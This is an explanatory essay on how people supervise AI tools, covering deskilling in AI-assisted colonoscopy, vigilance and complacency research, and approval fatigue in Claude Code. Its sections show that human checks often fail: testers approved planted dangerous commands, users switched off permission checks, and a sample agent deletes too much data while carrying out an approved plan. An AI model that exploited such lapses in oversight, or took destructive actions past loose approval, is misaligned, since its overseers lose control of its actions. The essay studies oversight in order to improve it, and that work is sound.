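An expert's checks can add more errors than they remove. Suppose an AI tool is right in 95 of 100 cases, and an expert who reviews its work catches 3 of its 5 errors but also overrules 6 of its correct answers. Together they make 8 errors, while the tool alone would have made 5. For the review to reduce errors, the expert must correct more errors than they introduce. This gets harder as the tool improves, because there are fewer errors to catch and more correct answers to overrule by mistake. This count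 treats all errors as equally serious.

The pathologists who were more confident in their unaided estimates relied slightly less on the AI, while those who were more confident when they had its help relied on it more. The pathologists' average confidence rose from 3.3 to 3.6 on a five-point scale once they could see the AI's estimate. If people feel surer because a machine agrees with them, or because they have agreed with the machine, their confidence is weak evidence that they have checked the answer. Writing down a judgement before seeing the AI's would at least make any change visible.

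The benefits of a tool do not vary consistently with experience either. Two trials tested the same AI product for colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. The software marks possible polyps, growths that can turn into cancer, on the live video. In both trials, the cutoff between inexperienced and experienced doctors was about 1,000 previous examinations.

In a Danish trial, *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a precancerous type of polyp, in 59.9% of patients when they used AI and 47.3% when they did not. Less experienced doctors showed no significant gain. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite pattern in Norway. Inexperienced doctors detected polyps of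 at least 5 millimetres in 31.9% of examinations before they had AI and 39.5% with it, while experienced doctors did not improve. The trials measured different outcomes in different groups of patients, so either pattern may be specific to its setting.

Domain expertise can also determine whether general advice is useful. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) cites a study of small business owners in Kenya who got business advice from GPT-4. The advice improved the results of owners who were already doing well and worsened those of owners who were struggling, possibly because the stronger owners were better at telling which suggestions suited their business. But in other jobs, such as answering customer calls, less skilled workers usually gained the most from AI. Using a good suggested reply may take less judgement than choosing a business strategy.

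### How experienced users supervise agents

A coding agent takes actions as well as giving advice, so its user must decide what to approve in advance and when to step in. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how people do this with Claude Code, the AI company's coding agent. By default, the user must approve each action, but users can choose to approve everything automatically. People who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times used automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for those with about 750 sessions.

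Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops, typically about 45 seconds.) Anthropic infers that people supervise differently as they gain experience, moving from checking each step before it happens to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

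This is plausible, but the figures do not show that experienced users catch more mistakes. Beginners who can refuse an action before it starts have less need to interrupt it, so some of the increase in interruptions may just replace refusals. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* puts less weight on the increase. Experienced users still leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted.

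Many of the times users interrupt an AI agent have nothing to do with errors. Anthropic used its Claude model to classify 500,000 interruptions. In 32% of them, users stepped in to correct the agent or give it missing technical information. In 17%, they did so because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7%, because they had enough help to continue alone. Anthropic did not measure how many mistakes users missed.

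The comparison may also reflect who keeps using the product, since people who found the agent unreliable may have quit long before their 750th session, leaving a group that was more trusting from the start. Some users may approve everything because of approval fatigue, the habit of accepting requests without reading them. The number of sessions also measures experience with Claude Code rather than programming skill, so a programmer with 20 years of experience starts as a beginner, and someone who has never learned to program can become an experienced user in a few months.

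People also supervised agents less closely on harder tasks. Among businesses and developers who built their own agents on Anthropic's models, a human appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler (a program that translates code into instructions for a computer). Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical when there are many, and that complex tasks may come from more experienced users. Anthropic could not see whether people reviewed the work later.

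### Losing the skill that checking requires

An experienced user can supervise an agent loosely only if they can still recognise trouble, and this skill may fade without practice. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem, mainly in industrial plants, in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate a process partly because they consider human operators unreliable, but they leave the operators to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Operators who rarely control the process themselves lose the skill to do it, yet they have to take over in unusual conditions, which require the most skill.

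The best-known evidence of this in medical AI is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). It studied 19 doctors at four colonoscopy centres in Poland, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres began to use AI on some days and not on others. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before this change and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648. The difference of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained significant after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

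Budzyń and colleagues say the doctors may have become less motivated or less careful when they worked without AI. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when AI was on, perhaps because they were waiting for it to mark a polyp. If doctors kept this habit when they worked without AI, they would have missed more polyps.

But at the same time, on 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, which allowed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been busier. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than without it a few months earlier, although this fall was not statistically significant. A change in the patients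 would explain a fall in examinations both with and without AI.

Chance may also have exaggerated the effect. The two centres with the highest detection rates at the start had the largest falls, which is what would happen if those rates had been high by luck. The number per examination of advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, did not change. Replying to letters about the study, three of the researchers described it as a source of hypotheses, not firm conclusions.

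In one of these letters, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that a decline in unaided detection is not necessarily harmful. When a tool reliably does part of their job, doctors may move their attention to other tasks, such as making sure they have seen the whole bowel wall. The letter considered this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. It recommended measuring performance with and without AI separately and scheduling regular practice without it.

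*Augmentation or erosion?*, the review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study. The later Norwegian trial by Pedersen and colleagues found no such loss. Its 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before AI was introduced and 27.2% after it was removed. Inexperienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but this increase almost disappeared once the researchers adjusted for which doctor had performed each examination.

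Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be temporary. In that case, the Polish doctors were looking less carefully but still knew how to find polyps. A missed polyp would be just as bad for the patient, but a hospital could fix the problem more easily. The Norwegian trial does not rule out a modest loss of skill, though. Some of the inexperienced doctors did fewer than 30 examinations after the AI was removed, most of the 13 had used it for only about 100, and neither study shows what happens after ten years.

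Beginners face a different risk, that of never acquiring the skill. Shen and Tamkin studied this in 52 programmers learning Trio, a set of Python tools for running several operations at once. All of them had at least a year of experience with Python. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, and a randomly chosen half could use a chatbot based on GPT-4o that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

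The group with AI scored 50% on average and the group without it 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. Still, everyone in the AI group completed both tasks, while four people in the other group ran out of time. Scores differed most on questions about debugging, or finding and explaining errors in code, a skill programmers need to check an AI's work. The researchers think the group without AI learned more because they ran into more errors and had to fix them on their own.

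How people used the chatbot seemed to matter. The researchers watched the screen recordings and described six patterns:

| How the programmer used AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then let it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
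| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

Programmers who asked the chatbot only about concepts took about two and a half minutes longer than those who had it write everything, and scored far higher. But the groups were tiny, and the programmers chose their own approach. People who ask for explanations may be better learners with or without AI, so the table does not prove that other programmers would learn as much by switching to that approach.

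The experiment was also short and artificial. The researchers gave people little reason to learn, because they paid a flat fee and told them to work as fast as they could. The quiz came right after the tasks, so it did not test what people would remember a month later or whether the AI group would catch up with more practice. The tool was a chatbot, and Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents to reduce learning further, because their users spend less time thinking about what to ask. They did not test this. A beginner who hands a whole project to an agent may meet none of the errors that the other programmers learned from.

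## How attention fades when a tool is usually right

Even experts miss mistakes when they aren't paying attention, and attention tends to fade when a tool is usually right, for at least three reasons. People get worse at noticing occasional signals the longer they watch for them (the vigilance decrement). They monitor a machine less once its performance seems steady (complacency), and they often miss things they seldom find (the low-prevalence effect). All three can happen at once, but they have different causes, so a remedy for one may not help with another.

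### Watching for too long

During the Second World War, British airmen used radar to search the Bay of Biscay for German submarines. They were well trained and highly motivated, but the longer they watched, the more often they missed the blips on their screens. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. In his Clock Test, participants watched a pointer step around a dial and reported its occasional double steps. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a book on the workload of tank crews and similar teams, participants' accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly for the rest of the two-hour session.

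In later experiments, the decline was usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it happened in the first 15. When harmless events are more frequent, people miss more signals and their performance usually declines faster, even if signals make up the same proportion of all events. If this carries over to coding agents, one that asks for approval every few seconds would be harder to supervise than one that asks every few minutes.

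Researchers disagree about what declines. A watcher who misses more signals may have become less able to recognise them or more reluctant to report them. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people make judgements under uncertainty, distinguishes between sensitivity, which is how well a person can tell a signal from a harmless event, and the criterion, which is how much evidence the person needs before reporting a signal.

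*The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, traces the dispute about declining vigilance to two experiments published in 1963. Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found that people became more reluctant to report a signal, while Jane Mackworth and a colleague found that they became less able to tell signals from noise. In the same year, two other psychologists suggested that people sometimes look away or daydream, and so stop attending to the display altogether. These lapses would reduce both correct reports and false alarms, which makes them hard to distinguish from the other two explanations. They may be the most relevant explanation for AI tools, whose users often have other windows open.

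In a 1958 experiment, 30-second interruptions every five minutes greatly reduced the decline. Norman Mackworth found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or eliminate it, but that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. A notice telling users to stay alert is therefore unlikely to achieve much by itself.

### Getting used to a steady machine

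Mackworth's volunteers did all the watching themselves, so the vigilance decrement can occur without automation. Complacency develops when a machine does the watching and a person is supposed to catch what it misses. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. In the study, 40 people flew a simulated aircraft on a computer in four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the gauges for malfunctions.

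For some participants, the system caught the same percentage of malfunctions throughout. For others, it alternated between low and high reliability every 10 minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant system were much worse than the others at noticing the malfunctions it missed. But when people had only the gauges to watch, they detected malfunctions very efficiently, and the system's reliability made no difference. Complacency in this experiment therefore depended on having other work to do, unlike the vigilance decrement, which appears even without it.

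*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes a closely matching experiment with 24 adults in more detail. The gauges malfunctioned 16 times in every 10 minutes. At high reliability, the system caught 14 malfunctions (87.5%) and left 2 for the participant. At low reliability, it caught 9 (56.25%) and left 7. The researchers told participants to focus on steering and fuel, but warned them that the system was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed.

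After the first 40 minutes, people whose system varied in reliability caught more than 80% of the malfunctions it missed, while those whose system had constant reliability continued to miss many. For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the automated monitoring off. The people who had used the constant system improved but still did worse than the others.

When the system's reliability stayed constant, people did about equally badly whether it caught 87.5% of malfunctions or only 56.25%. This suggests that a consistent machine can make people complacent even if it is not very accurate. The groups were small, though, so the experiment could have missed a real difference between the two levels. It also used gauges that visibly strayed when something went wrong. A chatbot's wrong answer often looks just like a right one, so its users may get less evidence that they should check more.

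### Missing what is rare

In most vigilance experiments, the signal is brief, so a moment's inattention is enough to miss it. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* contrasts these tasks with medical screening, where the image stays on the screen until the expert chooses to move on. People still miss rare targets under these conditions, as the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues showed in a 2005 paper, *Rare items often missed in visual searches*. Such experiments compare how many targets people miss when targets are rare and when they are common, usually appearing in half of the images.

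Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) report in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that people missed about 10% of common targets but 30 to 40% of rare ones in experiments by Wolfe's group and others. They also combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that people needed stronger evidence before reporting a target when targets were rare. This threshold, called the criterion, rose by about 1.8 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.1), while people's sensitivity, or ability to distinguish targets from harmless items, did not change significantly. The true change in criterion may be smaller, because small studies tended to have the largest effects, a possible sign that journals favoured striking results. More than half of the eligible comparisons also lacked the necessary data.

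Professional radiologists and airport screeners did not differ significantly from novices in this analysis. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 breast X-rays with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of an urban hospital over nine months. Six radiologists later read the same 100 X-rays in a session where half of the cases had cancer. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers during routine work than in that session.

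Some of these misses may be slips. When targets are rare, people get used to answering "nothing there" and do so faster. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that many misses in their laboratory task were hasty responses that people corrected when allowed to. An undo button might let users correct some of these misses. But *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, a 2026 paper, describes the low-prevalence effect as resistant to most attempts to reduce it, and cites evidence that it also makes drivers less likely to notice road hazards.

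Feedback reduced the vigilance decrement in Mackworth's experiments, but Caruso and colleagues found that telling people after every image whether they were right made the low-prevalence effect larger. When targets are rare, nearly all of this feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, so people come to expect no target. An AI tool that congratulated users each time they approved a harmless action could have the same effect.

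### Why experts are also complacent

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, explains complacency and automation bias as overlapping results of how people divide their attention. Someone with several tasks has to neglect some of them at least briefly, and a task that a machine seems to be handling is an obvious one to neglect. If the machine fails to raise an alarm, the person may miss the problem because they aren't looking at the display that would reveal it, which is an omission error. The person may also make a commission error by following wrong advice from the machine, either because they didn't look for evidence against it or because they looked at that evidence without taking it in.

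Dividing attention this way is often sensible, because constantly watching a reliable machine would leave less time for tasks that need a person. But people cannot easily tell while working whether they are checking too little, because skipping a check has no visible consequence as long as the machine is right. Each correct result can make skipping the next check seem more reasonable.

The review found complacency in both novices and experts, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. It also concluded that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, and that training and instructions cannot prevent it. Adding a second person to check the tool's output may therefore help less than expected, particularly if both people see the tool's recommendation before forming their own judgment.

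These conclusions allow for differences in degree. In the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, wrong suggestions misled very experienced radiologists less often than inexperienced ones. Ordinary practice with a reliable tool may do little to keep users attentive, because the tool is usually right. In the flight simulations, the participants who stayed alert had used a system whose performance kept changing.

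### Approval fatigue in coding agents

Users of a coding agent that asks permission before each action are in a similar position to the people in these experiments. Almost every request is harmless, and the user usually has something else to do. The best direct evidence that users stop reading such requests (approval fatigue) comes from *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which Anthropic published when it replaced most permission requests in its coding agent with automated checks.

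In the experiment, 1,053 paid testers recruited through a research company worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the researchers were measuring. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which could not run even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

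The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. All three mechanisms could contribute, because by the later requests testers had worked longer, seen more evidence that the agent was harmless and had more reason to expect another harmless command. Anthropic does not report whether the dangerous command's position was random. If it was not, testers who reached 50 requests may also have differed from the others, for example by approving everything quickly.

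*The vigilance decrement* compares three experiments in which people began by missing roughly 15 to 33% of signals. Anthropic's testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even near the start, so attention lost during the session cannot explain most of their misses. Some may have learned to click through requests in earlier work. Others may have read the command but lacked the expertise to see why it was dangerous. The experiment did not separate these explanations, but it could have done so by showing other testers the same commands and asking whether each was safe.

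The testers also had none of their own code or data at risk, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer whose work the agent could delete. But knowing that someone was evaluating them may have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic was justifying a product change it wanted to make, and it chose what to compare and report. The sample was large enough that chance is unlikely to have moved the overall figure by more than about two percentage points, but sample size does not correct for differences between how people behave in a test and how they behave with their own projects.

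In ordinary use, people approved 97% of individual permission requests in Claude Code. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users approve by reflex, but the figure is weak evidence by itself. If only one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a reviewer who refused only the dangerous ones would approve 99.9%. How often people avoid the requests altogether is better evidence. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules to approve some commands automatically, and nearly all of them had rules broad enough to let almost any command through. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. These choices may reflect fatigue, but some users may have decided that their work was unimportant enough, or their backups good enough, to accept the risk.

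Claude Code can propose a plan before it starts work, and users rejected 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of individual requests. A plan describes in ordinary language what the agent will do, so users can compare it with what they want. Judging a single command may require technical knowledge and an understanding of how the command fits into the task. Plans also come up less often, usually before the work has begun, when changing direction is easy. Refusing a command halfway through can stall a job the user wants finished.

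Another likely reason is that plans more often need changes. A user may reject a safe plan because it is too ambitious or uses the wrong programming library. If about four plans in ten need revision, users learn that plans are worth reading, just as people in search experiments find more targets when targets are common. If this explanation is right, plans would lose some of their advantage as agents got better at writing them. Anthropic did not test any of these explanations. An experiment could test them by planting the same mistake in plans and in single requests, and varying how often each contained other mistakes.

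Even careful review of a plan cannot catch mistakes the agent makes later, when carrying it out. A user may approve a sensible plan to tidy a database, and the agent may then choose a command that deletes too much. The plan shows whether the agent has understood the goal, but a person or an automated system still has to check the actions that could do serious damage.

### Drivers of partly automated cars

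Drivers of partly automated cars must monitor a system that usually steers and brakes correctly. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a US research charity, has begun a study of how this affects them, described in *Prevalence of Drowsy & Distracted Driving While Using Partial Driving Automation* (2025). The foundation and the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute will analyse recordings of more than 230 drivers, each followed for up to 18 months. They will compare how often drivers are drowsy or distracted when the automation is on and when it is available but off. The June 2025 announcement contains no results, so the study does not yet show whether reliable automation reduces attention.

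Earlier evidence is mixed. A fact sheet from the AAA Foundation (2020) covers two sets of recordings of drivers whose cars had lane-keeping assistance and adaptive cruise control, which keeps a distance from the car ahead. In one set, drivers seemed drowsy in 5.4% of the sampled periods with both systems on and 3.4% with neither on. In the other, where drivers used their own cars, drowsiness was rare, but drivers did things other than driving more often when both systems were on. These activities did not significantly change the rate of crashes, near-crashes and similar events in either set, and too few events involved drowsiness to draw conclusions about its effect.

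Newer studies also suggest that drivers are more distracted when they use partial automation. Reuters' *Drivers more likely to be distracted while using partial automation tech* (2024) covers month-long studies of Tesla's Autopilot and Volvo's Pilot Assist by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research group. Drivers were more likely to check their phones or eat while using these systems, and some easily got around the features meant to keep them attentive. *Are Drivers More Distracted with Level 2 Automated Technologies?*, a 2026 analysis of four sets of recordings, found that drivers tended to shift their attention away from driving when such systems were on.

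This fits with complacency, in which people shift their attention to other tasks when a machine seems to be working well. But drivers choose when to turn the automation on. If they use it mainly on long, empty roads, or when they already feel sleepy or want to send a message, they will seem less attentive while using it even if the automation doesn't affect their attention. The AAA Foundation plans to examine whether drivers do this. Drowsiness also differs from complacency, because a drowsy driver may be trying hard to watch the road. Drowsiness can come from monotony or from sleep loss, and sleep loss would impair the driver in any car.

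### One fault in 10,000

Suppose a reviewer checks 200 items a day from an AI tool, and one item in 10,000 has a serious fault. On average, a fault will appear once every 50 working days. About two in three reviewers would finish their first 20 days without seeing the tool fail. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues suggested in 1992 that complacency could limit human performance even with automation that was 99 to 100% reliable, though they did not test systems that reliable.

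The closest evidence comes from Airport Scanner, a phone game in which players look for banned items in simulated X-rays of luggage. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (Mitroff and Biggs, 2014) analysed millions of these searches. Players found 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Each tenfold fall in an item's frequency reduced detection by a similar amount.

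If one item in 10,000 has a fault, the fault rate is 0.01%, far below the 0.15% cutoff, so the reviewer might catch fewer than 27% of faults. But the comparison is uncertain, because the players were amateurs with nothing at stake who had to look for 78 kinds of banned item. A professional looking for one familiar kind of fault could do much better.

Signal detection theory shows how even an alert and skilled reviewer could miss most of the faults. Suppose the average fault looks three standard deviations more suspicious than the average good item, and suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for both. The reviewer flags every item that looks more suspicious than some threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but also makes it more likely that the fault will get through:

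| Good items wrongly flagged in 10,000 | Chance of catching a fault |
|---|---|
| About 670 | 93% |
| 100 | 75% |
| 10 | 46% |
| 1 | 24% |

A reviewer who wrongly flagged 670 items for each real fault would waste a lot of time, and colleagues would probably complain. If the reviewer raised their threshold for flagging until there were only 10 false alarms per real fault, they would miss more than half of the faults, despite being just as able and attentive as before. Rest breaks would not prevent these misses, although they could prevent further ones caused by the vigilance decrement. Whether a lower threshold is worth the extra false alarms depends on how serious a missed fault would be.

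Making faults more common can change the reviewer's expectations. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, made people more willing to report targets in later searches where they were rare. An employer could similarly add 100 known faults to every 10,000 items, bringing faults to about 1% of the total. But the planted faults would have to resemble the real ones. Mitroff thinks the game's players adjusted to the frequency of each kind of item separately, so a reviewer who often finds planted spelling mistakes may still overlook a wrong drug dose.

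## When checking an answer does not pay

An output's checking cost is the time and effort a user must spend to find out whether it is right. A reviewer who expects one serious fault in 10,000 items may decide that looking for it isn't worth the time. If each check takes a minute, the reviewer will spend about 167 hours for every fault found, even if they never miss one. Several recent experiments have tested whether people rely less on wrong AI answers when they have more to gain from being right. The results conflict, perhaps because payment motivates people to try harder but doesn't help them recognize when the tool is wrong.

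### Why a rational user may accept a less accurate tool

*When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2026) presents a simple model of this choice. A user sees an AI tool's answer to a task and either accepts it or solves the task alone. The model has five quantities:

- P_AI is the probability that the AI's answer is right.
- P_H is the probability that the user would be right when working alone.
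- γ (gamma) is what the user gains if the final answer is right.
- β (beta) is what the user loses if it is wrong.
- λ (lambda) is the effort of solving the task alone, in the same units as γ and β.

Accepting the AI's answer is worth P_AI × γ − (1 − P_AI) × β on average, which simplifies to P_AI(γ + β) − β. Solving the task alone is worth P_H(γ + β) − β − λ, because the user spends the effort whether or not the answer turns out to be right. The user therefore does at least as well by accepting when

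P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β)

The last term is how much accuracy the user will give up to avoid the effort of solving the task. It shrinks as the stakes rise, but it reaches zero only if the task takes no effort.

Suppose a user working alone is right 85% of the time, gains 1 for a right answer, loses 1 for a wrong one and loses 0.2 to the effort of working alone. The user does better by accepting a tool's answers if the tool's accuracy is above a threshold of 0.85 − 0.2/2, or 75%. This user would accept answers from a tool that is wrong in almost 25% of cases, although working alone would reduce the error rate to 15%. If the gain and loss both rise to 10, the threshold rises to 84%, and the user gives up at most one percentage point of accuracy.

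The model assumes that the user loses something when the answer is wrong. In an extension that is not in the paper, someone else bears the loss, so β = 0 and γ = 1, and the threshold falls to 65%. If the tool is right 70% of the time, accepting its answer is worth 0.70 to the user and solving the task alone is worth 0.65, so the user accepts. This doubles the chance of an error from 15% to 30%. If an error causes a patient or client a loss of 1, that person's expected loss rises by 0.15, while the user gains 0.05.

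Holstein and colleagues call the effort term a misalignment because it leads people to defer to a less accurate tool even when they know exactly how accurate it is. But someone who accepts a slightly worse film recommendation to save ten minutes may have made a good trade, and nobody else is worse off. The trade is harder to defend when one person saves the time and another suffers from the error.

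### Quick checks

The model also leaves out partial checking. Users can often open a cited page or run a program on one example instead of redoing all the work. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) describes a model in which the user chooses how deeply to check, from looking for obvious errors to repeating the calculation or consulting an expert. In that model, a small change in the user's or the AI's ability can abruptly switch the user's best choice from checking the output to accepting it.

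Adding a quick check to the earlier example shows how this can happen. Suppose the check reduces the value to the user by 0.05, catches 60% of the tool's errors and never flags a right answer. When it finds an error, the user solves the task alone. If the tool is right 75% of the time, using the check is worth 0.675 to the user, compared with 0.5 for either accepting every answer unchecked or solving every task alone. The final answer is right about 88% of the time, which is better than the user or the tool could do alone.

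Each error the check finds is worth 1.5 to the user, because it replaces a certain loss of 1 with an attempt worth 0.5 on average. The check therefore pays for itself only if the tool's error rate × 0.6 × 1.5 is more than 0.05, which means an error rate above 5.6%. With a more accurate tool, the user does better to accept everything unchecked. The cutoff depends on the stakes:

| What the user gains or loses | Accuracy at which the user accepts the AI's answer instead of solving the task alone | Error rate above which the quick check pays |
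|---|---|---|
| Gains 1 or loses 1 | 75% | 5.6% |
| Gains 10 or loses 10 | 84% | 0.5% |
| Gains 1, and someone else bears the loss | 65% | 13% |

These figures are invented, but they suggest that checking becomes worthwhile when the user has more at stake or when the check takes less effort, for example because the interface is better.

### Paying people to work alone

Holstein and colleagues proposed a bonus for users who solve a task alone and get it right. In the model, a bonus of λ/P_H exactly offsets the effort of solving the task. In the first example this is about 0.24, and the user would then accept an answer only from a tool at least as accurate as they are. A bonus of 0.5 would be too large, because it would raise the accuracy the user requires to 96%, and they would reject a tool that was right 95% of the time.

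The researchers tested bonuses on 180 people in the US, who had five minutes to identify the objects in up to 30 distorted images. For each image, participants saw the AI's answer and a confidence rating. They could accept the answer or choose one of 16 categories themselves. The researchers selected the images so that the AI was right about half the time.

They randomly assigned 60 people to each of three payment schemes, all with a maximum of £1.80. One group earned 6p for every right answer, however they reached it. A second group earned 3p for a right answer and a fixed bonus of 3p if they chose to solve the image themselves. The third group also earned 3p for a right answer, plus a targeted bonus of 6p for solving an image themselves, but only when the AI's confidence was below 50%.

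| Result | No bonus | Fixed bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer | 51% | 13% | 20% |
| Accuracy on all images | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy on images where people usually do better than the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Accuracy on images where the AI usually does better than people | 81.4% | 84.1% | 87.1% |
| Average number of images completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

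Both bonuses greatly reduced how often people accepted the AI's answer, by 1.59 standard deviations for the fixed bonus and 1.34 for the targeted one. They changed overall accuracy by only about a tenth of a standard deviation, in opposite directions. The paper reports even these differences as highly significant (p < 0.001), but this is doubtful because, with 60 people in each group, a difference of 0.09 standard deviations would normally give a t-value of about 0.5, not the reported 5.0. The way the researchers weighted the data probably exaggerates its precision. The targeted bonus had a larger effect, of 0.25 standard deviations, on the images where people usually do better than the AI, but with such small groups, that difference could also be due to chance.

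People with the targeted bonus found the task more mentally demanding than people without a bonus did. They also completed the fewest images, though only the difference from the fixed-bonus group was clearly larger than chance would produce. Multiplying accuracy by the number of images gives roughly 15 right answers per person with the targeted bonus, 16 with no bonus and 17 with the fixed one. An employer who wanted the most right answers in five minutes might therefore prefer not to pay the targeted bonus.

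Many participants gamed the fixed bonus by choosing to solve an image themselves and then entering the answer the AI had already given them. Holstein and colleagues reported matching rates of 45% with the fixed bonus, 32% with the targeted bonus and 17% with no bonus. Some matches must have been honest, since anyone who solves an image correctly will agree with the AI whenever it is right. But participants also admitted to gaming, including one who wrote that if they were fairly sure and the AI agreed, they would take the extra payment.

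On the images where the AI usually does better, people with the fixed bonus accepted its answer only 30% of the time, compared with 73% without a bonus, yet their accuracy rose slightly. Gaming may also explain this result, because people may have formally rejected the AI's answers while still using them. A company that measured independent judgement by counting rejected suggestions could therefore overestimate it. Hiding the AI's answer until the user had committed to one would prevent this kind of gaming.

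### Following a chatbot's wrong answers

In these image tasks, people could see the AI's confidence. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) studied what happens when a chatbot sounds equally sure whether it is right or wrong. They define "cognitive surrender" as adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of using one's own intuition or reasoning.

Their three experiments used seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has an intuitive but wrong answer. In a well-known example from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o as often as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the intuitive wrong answer to others, chosen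 at random, with a short explanation each time.

In the first experiment, 121 people had no chatbot and 238 had access to one. Those with access consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% of the time if it was wrong. People without a chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with access solved 71.0% when the chatbot was set to give the right answer and 31.5% when it was set to give the wrong one. People with access also rated their confidence higher, at 77% on average, compared with 65% for people without a chatbot.

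The 80% figure overstates how often the chatbot changed someone's mind. The chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people tend to reach by intuition, and people working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong, so many of those who followed bad advice would probably have given the same answer without it. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is better evidence of harm because it compares people who had a misleading chatbot with people who had none.

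Using the chatbot was also a reasonable strategy overall. Although it was wrong about half the time, people with access to it solved about 51% of the puzzles on average, slightly more than people without it. The harm came from users failing to tell when its answers were wrong and when they were correct.

The second experiment, with 485 people, gave some participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. The time limit reduced accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6% on puzzles without the chatbot, and from 51.9% to 38.9% on puzzles where it was available. Part of the fall came from people who ran out of time, because Shaw and Nave counted missing answers as wrong. The limit did not make people consult the chatbot more often (50% of puzzles, compared with 54% without a limit) or follow its wrong answers more often (72%, compared with 75%).

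This differs from the pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, in which experts relied more on AI during a countdown, possibly because they saw the AI's estimate automatically, while consulting a chatbot takes time that people under pressure are trying to save. Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, time pressure still reduced accuracy from 20% to 12% when its advice was wrong. Those who rejected a wrong answer had less time to find the right one.

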